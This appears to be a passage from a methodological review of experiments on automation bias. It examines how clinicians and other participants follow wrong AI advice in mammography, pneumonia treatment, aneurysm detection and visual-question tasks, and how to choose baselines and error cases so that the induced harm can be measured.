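### Hospital clinicians who started without AI

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) has a better baseline. The researchers gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. An AI predicted whether each of 45 patients had each condition, making 135 predictions in total. The researchers picked out 28 of these predictions,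 nearly all of them wrong.

Each clinician handled three randomly chosen patients without AI, then six with it. For three of the six, at least one of the 28 bad predictions applied. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and the other 134 to selective prediction, which replaced each bad prediction with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

| On the 28 predictions | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
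|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat patients who did | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The patients whom clinicians assessed without AI could be any of the 45, so an average over all of them would have been a poor baseline. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing decisions only on the 28 predictions. The design implies about 17 unaided decisions per prediction and about 16 with the prediction on screen, which is enough to estimate an average but too few to judge which individual cases were harmful.

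The excess error rate is 12 points, so about 38 of every 50 wrong decisions made with bad predictions on screen would have been expected without them. Clinicians' accuracy without predictions was again not far above chance, so the same AI might raise the error rate more on cases they find easier.

The difference between the two accuracies is significant (p < 0.001) even though their 95% intervals overlap widely, at 47% to 75% without AI and 36% to 65% with bad predictions. This is possible because each interval allows for variation between patients and between clinicians, much of which cancels out when the same patients and clinicians appear in both conditions.

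The main weakness is that the unaided patients always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later decisions. (A randomisation fault also let some clinicians meet the same patient twice, but the results held when the researchers left out the second encounters.)

The group with withheld predictions is a poor baseline, even though its members were randomly assigned and saw the same kinds of patients at the same stage. These clinicians knew that an AI had examined the patient and withheld a prediction, and they could still see its other predictions. They were significantly more likely than clinicians working without AI to fail to treat patients. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took the missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. Using this group as the baseline would therefore understate the harm, putting it at only 5 points.

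That explanation fits the results better than tiredness does, because unnecessary treatment hardly changed. Still, the overall difference in accuracy between the withheld condition (55%) and the unaided condition (62%) wasn't statistically significant. A third group that handled all nine patients without AI would have separated the effect of the message from the effect of the order.

The unaided baseline also helps show whether weaker knowledge explains a larger drop in accuracy among less trained clinicians, which the mammography experiment couldn't show. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less medical training than physicians, were right 66% of the time alone and 48% with bad predictions. Physicians' accuracy fell from 62% to 52%. The less trained group did at least as well unaided, so its larger drop is hard to attribute to weaker knowledge. The researchers treat this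 comparison as exploratory and did not test its statistical significance.

### Reading the same scans twice

Another way to get an unaided baseline is to have clinicians read the same scans with and without AI, several weeks apart. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms alone, then read them again with AI six weeks later.

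On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers to between five and six. This drop is measured from unaided readings of the same mammograms, most of which readers could get right alone. (Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, calls unaided detection "32 percent higher". The difference is 32 percentage points, which makes unaided detection 82% higher.)

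But on 14 mammograms where the AI had wrongly marked something as suspicious, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. Taib and colleagues suggest that people may dismiss false alarms, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. That would explain why readers did no worse with the AI, but not why they improved.

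One possible explanation is that the "wrong" prompts contained some useful information. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram with three AI prompts, two scored at 35 out of 100 for suspicion and one at 10. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm when reading it without the AI, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

Another possibility is that readers became less willing to call women back in the second round. They would then miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, which matches the results on both sets of error cases. Because readers always had the AI in the second round, we can't tell how much of the 32-point drop came from the AI not flagging the cancers and how much from a general reluctance to call women back.

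Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, balanced the order of reading with and without AI. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. In the first of two sessions, they read one set of scans with AI and the other without, and in the second they swapped the sets. The AI had raised a false alarm on ten of the scans.

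| Readings with "certainly no aneurysm" where the AI raised a false alarm | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

All three groups gave these findings almost the same ratings without AI, so those ratings can't explain their different reactions. This is better evidence than the mammography experiment that experience protects against false alarms, although each group had only three radiologists.

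The drop from 19 to 7 isn't a count of new errors, because a radiologist who moved from "certainly not" to "likely not" still gave the right answer. Across all 20 scans, the inexperienced group's specificity (the share of aneurysm-free cases correctly identified) fell from 81% to 66%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The harm was clearer on the AI's false alarms, where inexperienced radiologists recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with the AI and 9 without it.

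### Advice from language models

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors agree with wrong advice they never see, which most studies have to estimate. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only about half of them, chosen at random.

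When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of the consultations where it was visible and 38.8% of those where it wasn't, after adjusting for differences between doctors and cases. About 70% of the matches with visible advice would therefore have been expected even if the advice had been hidden. A researcher who had recorded only the 55.8% could have attributed all of the matches to the assistant.

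The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The cases being compared also aren't quite the same. The assistant based its suggestions on the conversation, and when doctors could see them, it also prompted the doctors with questions to ask. Good questions could have led the assistant to the right diagnosis on easier cases, so that its remaining errors with visible advice came from harder ones. Random assignment makes the two full sets of consultations comparable, but not necessarily the subsets in which the assistant was wrong.

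Some doctors may also have swapped one wrong diagnosis for another, especially as the cases were deliberately difficult. Without help, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 62.3% of consultations, compared with 74.6% with the assistant. So the assistant improved performance overall, and the experiment leaves open whether its mistakes did harm. (The company that makes it, Medsys AI, is among the researchers' listed affiliations.)

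An experiment with a randomised control group can still include unfair comparisons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with either no AI or one of three forms of GPT-4 advice. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 80.0% of the time if it came first in a list of five possibilities, 30.6% if GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis, and 30.4% if it gave step-by-step reasoning.

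Those rates come from different sets of cases. GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven cases in the list format, five in the single-diagnosis format and four in the step-by-step format. The list may have encouraged people to follow bad advice, or GPT-4's extra errors in that format may have been diagnoses that radiologists would often have given anyway. The control group diagnosed all 20 cases, so counting how often its members gave the same wrong diagnoses as GPT-4 would help separate the two explanations.

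The next table applies the four questions to the main studies.

| Study | Unaided clinicians measured? | Same cases? | Unaided performance on the error cases | Starting point of the reported drop or difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | No | No | Unknown | Accuracy on other mammograms with right suggestions |
| Rainey and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but single images became whole examinations | 62.3% right | The same people's answers before feedback |
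| Jabbour and colleagues | Yes, always first | Yes, as group averages | 62% right | Unaided decisions on the same 28 predictions |
| Taib and colleagues | Yes, always first | Yes | 71% of missed cancers found, 21% of false alarms cleared | The same readers six weeks earlier |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, in balanced order | Yes | 62% rated "certainly no aneurysm" | The same readers without AI |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Yes, at random | Same pool, but the error cases may differ | 62.3% right in the top three, across all cases | Agreement with wrong suggestions that doctors never saw |

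## How the choice of cases affects trust and generality

The harm from wrong advice is easier to measure on cases people can solve alone, but people are also likely to notice the AI's errors on these cases and may then doubt its later answers. An experiment with many such cases could find little harm partly because the errors made people more cautious.

### Errors on easy cases and trust

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2006 study by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson as evidence that failures on easy tasks are more noticeable and damage trust more. Madhavan and colleagues had people search for targets with an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In another, it either missed targets or raised false alarms, and did so either only on difficult trials or on both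 easy and difficult ones.

In both experiments, participants who had seen the aid make mistakes on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, which lowered their overall performance. The aid's missed targets and false alarms had similar effects.

Error trials can affect one another. Someone who catches an obvious mistake on the fifth case may reject wrong advice on the twelfth that would otherwise have misled them. A no-aid group doesn't solve this problem, because it shows how accurate people are alone, not how much they would have trusted an AI with less obvious mistakes.

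A more recent experiment did not find the same effect on behaviour. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, knowing they would earn 50 cents each time it succeeded.

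Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). The number of errors mattered more, with bids averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

This is weak evidence against an effect. The standard error was about 1 cent, so easy errors could have lowered bids by as much as 3 cents, about the same as the drop from one error to three. Easy errors also lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI is more than hard errors did (p = 0.036). Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people judged a system less accurate if its errors were on easy tasks.

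The experiment also differs from an overreliance experiment because participants bid before seeing the tool's output, so they never had to accept or reject a particular answer. The tool failed only on simple diagrams, and someone who noticed this could still bid confidently on complex ones. Errors on easy cases probably lower people's opinion of an AI, but it is less clear how often they change what people do with its advice.

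Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures affected trust and reliance more than its correct recommendations did. Errors early in a study may therefore change how participants respond to later ones. Experimenters can partly check for this by putting the error trials in random order and comparing the harm on each person's first error trial, which no earlier error can have affected, with the harm on later ones. If the harm shrinks, people may be learning to distrust the AI.

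The strictest design gives each participant only one error trial. With 80% no-aid accuracy and a 25% switching rate, an experiment needs about 80 answers in each group, so the AI group would need about 80 people, compared with slightly more than 20 if each person saw four errors. Withholding feedback also helps, but people can notice an obvious mistake without being told.

### Do people follow wrong advice more on hard cases?

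If people follow wrong advice more readily on hard cases, experiments that use only solvable cases will make them look more resistant to it than they are. Acceptance rates can't show whether they do, because more people would also get hard cases wrong without advice. This makes the higher acceptance rate on Vasconcelos and colleagues' medium mazes hard to interpret. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often leave out task difficulty when they measure appropriate reliance.

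In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 56 students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions while an automated aid recommended which way to turn. The researchers designed the aid to err more often on harder problems.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with advice to turn | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Wrong advice | 0% | 27% | 41% |
| Advice followed | 80.6% | 73.4% | 64.3% |

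Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely on the aid more when problems were hard. They suggest that participants, who got feedback after every trial, learned that the aid was less reliable on hard problems and trusted it less.

Part of the drop has a simpler explanation. Participants followed right advice 75.3% of the time and wrong advice 56.6% of the time. If those rates had applied at every level of difficulty, compliance would still have fallen from about 75% on easy problems to 68% on hard ones, just because more of the advice was wrong. That is about half of the 16-point drop. (The rates for wrong advice to turn left and right, 45.9% and 53.8%, are both below 56.6%, so the true figure may be lower. The mix of advice would then explain even more of the drop.)

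The experiment can't show whether people resist wrong advice better on easy problems, because the aid never made a mistake on one. It also had no unaided group. In *Guided By AI* (2024), participants trusted the AI very slightly less on a hard task than on an easy one, but the AI was also less accurate on the hard task, so difficulty alone may not explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this by having their aid make errors on both easy and difficult cases. In two experiments with 36 students each, participants judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. One version of the aid was right 82% of the time and another 50%. In the first experiment, people were 8 points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice on difficult shapes, and 4 points more accurate on easy ones. In the second, the difference was statistically significant only on difficult shapes.

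Those gaps combine the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice, but unaided trials make it possible to separate them roughly. In the first experiment, average accuracy with the aid was within about a point of unaided accuracy at both levels of difficulty. If the two are equal and the aid is right on a share c of trials, then:

harm from wrong advice = c × (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice)

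With c between 50% and 82%, the harm is about 4 to 7 points on difficult shapes and 2 to 3 on easy ones. People lost more right answers on the difficult shapes even though they started with fewer, so lower unaided accuracy can't explain the difference. The estimate is rough, since a one-point error in the averages would shift it by about one point.

The true harm on difficult shapes may also have been greater. Zhang and colleagues excluded four people who scored below 50% on difficult shapes when the more reliable aid was wrong, on the grounds that they weren't paying attention. But people who trusted the aid too much would also have scored low. Checking attention on unaided trials is safer, because excluding people for following wrong advice removes some of the harm the experiment is meant to measure.

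Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalyzed data from an earlier trip-planning experiment in which 258 people answered before and after seeing advice. On trials with wrong advice, final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across the six conditions, and task complexity appeared to matter a great deal (p < 0.001). After Liu adjusted for the accuracy of people's first answers on the same trials, the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.119).

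Much of the apparent effect of complexity was therefore there before anyone saw the advice. But this is a poor test of whether complexity makes people easier to mislead, because the wrong advice hardly misled anyone. Average accuracy was 47.3% before the advice and 45.7% after it.

A raw count of overreliance can exaggerate the harm of relying on AI for hard tasks. In a simulation from *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026), measured overreliance rose from about 0.02 to 0.38 as tasks became harder. But when the AI was poor and the tasks were hard, bad choices about when to use it did only moderate harm, because the simulated users would also have done badly alone.

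People accept more wrong AI answers on hard cases, but many of them would have answered wrongly without the advice. Some of the increase probably does reflect greater reliance on the AI, since people in several experiments switched more readily when they were unsure of their own answer. The switching rate on easy cases therefore likely understates the rate on hard ones. Even so, hard cases may not produce more errors caused by the advice, because fewer people start with a right answer to give up.

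### From the experiment to everyday use

Cases that people can usually solve are well suited to testing whether wrong advice can mislead people who would have been right. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system wants to know how often its own doctors will be misled, which also depends on how often the system is wrong and on which cases.

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and an experimenter sorts its cases into easy, medium and hard. The experimenter uses mostly easy cases as error trials, but the AI in use makes most of its mistakes on hard ones. All the numbers in this example are invented.

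| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases in use | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| AI's error rate in use | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Share of the AI's errors in use | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Share of the experiment's error trials | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| No-aid accuracy on error cases | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Switching rate among people right alone | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Induced errors per 100 error cases | 18 | 21 | 12 |
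| Acceptance rate | 28% | 51% | 82% |

To find the overall rate of induced errors, multiply the rate for each level of difficulty by its share of the errors and add the results:

in the experiment: 60% × 18 + 30% × 21 + 10% × 12 = 18.3 per 100 errors

in use: 10% × 18 + 30% × 21 + 60% × 12 = 15.3 per 100 errors

The acceptance rate, by contrast, rises from 40% in the experiment to 67% in use. A hospital's doctors would accept far more of the AI's mistakes than in the experiment, but a smaller share of the mistakes would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

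The AI is wrong on 5% of cases overall, or 50 in every 1,000. Users would accept about 34 of those 50 wrong answers, and about 8 of the 34 would be induced errors. (Deciding whether the AI is worth using also requires an estimate of how many mistakes its right answers prevent.)

The weights have to be shares of the AI's errors. In the example, half of all cases are easy, but only a tenth of the errors occur on easy cases, so weighting by the mix of all cases would give easy cases five times the weight they should have.

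An experimenter also needs error trials at every level of difficulty that matters in use. If the example had left out hard cases, we would know only that wrong advice can't induce errors on more than 30% of them, because people get only 30% right without aid. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 8 to 26 induced errors per 100 AI errors.

Including just a few hard cases makes the estimate imprecise. If each group gives 200 independent answers, divided as in the experiment, only 20 are on the hard cases, which carry 60% of the weight. The standard error of the reweighted estimate is then about 8 points. Dividing the 200 answers in proportion to the AI's errors in use would cut the standard error to about 4 points.

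Guessing where a deployed AI makes its mistakes can be risky. Pharmer and colleagues reasoned that a real navigation aid would make more errors on harder problems, which is plausible for ships. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite for people and language models on 19 kinds of simple question. The kinds that people found hardest tended to be easier for the models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The questions were written to make models fail, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere, but the result is a good reason to measure the mix of errors.

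Reweighting also assumes that, on cases of similar difficulty, wrong advice has the same effect in real use as in the experiment. Two other datasets in Liu's reanalysis show why that may be wrong. On trials with wrong advice, an art task and a dermatology task were about equally hard for their participants, whose first answers were right 51.2% and 51.0% of the time, respectively. After the advice, accuracy fell by 17 points in the art task and by 7 in the dermatology task. The art participants weren't experts, while the dermatology participants had an average of 15.5 years of experience, so either the task or the people could explain the difference.

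How often the AI is wrong can matter too. Liu also examined a chess experiment in which the AI's advice was 80% accurate for 20 trials and then 20% accurate for ten. Participants made good moves 70% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 21% in the next five and 33% in the last five. The initial fall reflects both the loss of good advice and the harm from bad advice. The partial recovery suggests that people relied on the AI less after seeing it fail repeatedly.

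People who use a mostly accurate AI at work may resemble the chess players just after the change, because they have had little reason to become suspicious. If so, an experiment in which half the advice is wrong could understate the harm from each error. Keeping errors rare makes the experiment more realistic but requires many more trials. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, a participant must see 100 cases to encounter five errors on average.

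### Where to find errors that people can catch

Natural errors on easy cases are becoming rare, at least from the best models. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people usually find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, would get about 12 of the 544 wrong in one pass.

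The best models would probably make even fewer mistakes on ordinary easy questions. The questions in this set come in groups of four, an original and three close variants, and Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five models available in May and June 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries.

They also kept an original only if at least three of four people solved it. People got 90.8% of the answers right on the final originals, but shrinking that score towards the 80.3% average for all 315 candidates suggests true accuracy was about 85%.

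These people would have done better by always accepting the best models' answers than by working alone. Calling someone careless for following a rare wrong answer would therefore be unfair unless they could have seen the mistake, for instance by counting the mugs again.

A weaker model produces many more errors to use as test cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the least accurate of the 18, got 68.7% right, so one pass would produce about 170 wrong answers. It is a realistic choice if people use it for the task, but its mistakes may differ in kind from those of a stronger model. Kelly and colleagues found 132 failures in which models slipped while carrying out a simple procedure on text, and 111 came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right answer and then wrote down a different one. Anyone who reads the working can catch that, so an experiment built on such errors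 may understate the harm a stronger model would do.

One practical advantage of weaker models is that their answers to the same question often vary between tries. Flash-Lite had an 84% chance, on average, of getting a question right at least once in four tries, but only a 53% chance of getting it right all four times. An experimenter can therefore collect a real right answer and a real wrong answer to the same question and show them to different people, so that the questions in error trials are as hard as those in other trials. This is rarely possible with the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra's figures were 97.9% and 97.5%, so it nearly always repeated its mistakes.

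For a more consistent model, the variants can help with matching. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had only one question the model ever got wrong. The model solved the other three on all six tries, so those three can serve as trials with correct advice. The experimenter still has to measure people's accuracy on each question, since Kelly and colleagues tested people only on the originals.

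Visual tasks are probably the best source of natural errors that people can catch. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, mostly because models misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026) offers another 2,876 visual questions designed to be easy for people, and models did badly on them. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), perception was the main cause of 53% of the 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models on 522 visual tasks. If every model tried every task once, about two in three attempts failed.

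By contrast, few people could have caught the model's natural errors in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, since only about one in five answers to the questions it got wrong was right when people worked without its suggestions.

People can check their answer to a visual task by looking again. Results from counting mugs may therefore generalize poorly to legal or medical advice, which people often can't check without specialist knowledge. A designer interested in such advice may learn more by testing specialists on cases in their own field.

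Planted errors are the only option when the AI almost never fails on suitable cases. They can show whether people would catch a mistake if the AI made one, but not how often the AI makes mistakes. Experimenters can make planted errors realistic by copying the form of real ones. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. For example, if there are four mugs without steam, "five" is a more realistic planted answer than "twelve", and harder to catch.

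How certain the advice sounds also matters. When they were wrong, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A planted error that sounds certain could therefore be more persuasive than a real one from some models. But if only the planted errors sound doubtful, participants may learn to spot them that way. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how often models hedge when they are right, so an experimenter should check this for the model being studied before deciding how often to hedge the correct advice.

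To estimate how much harm a particular system does in use, researchers still need a random sample of its real errors, which takes more work to collect as the system improves. If the system is wrong on 5% of cases, experts have to check about 1,000 randomly chosen answers to find 50 errors. If the error rate falls to 1%, they have to check about 5,000.
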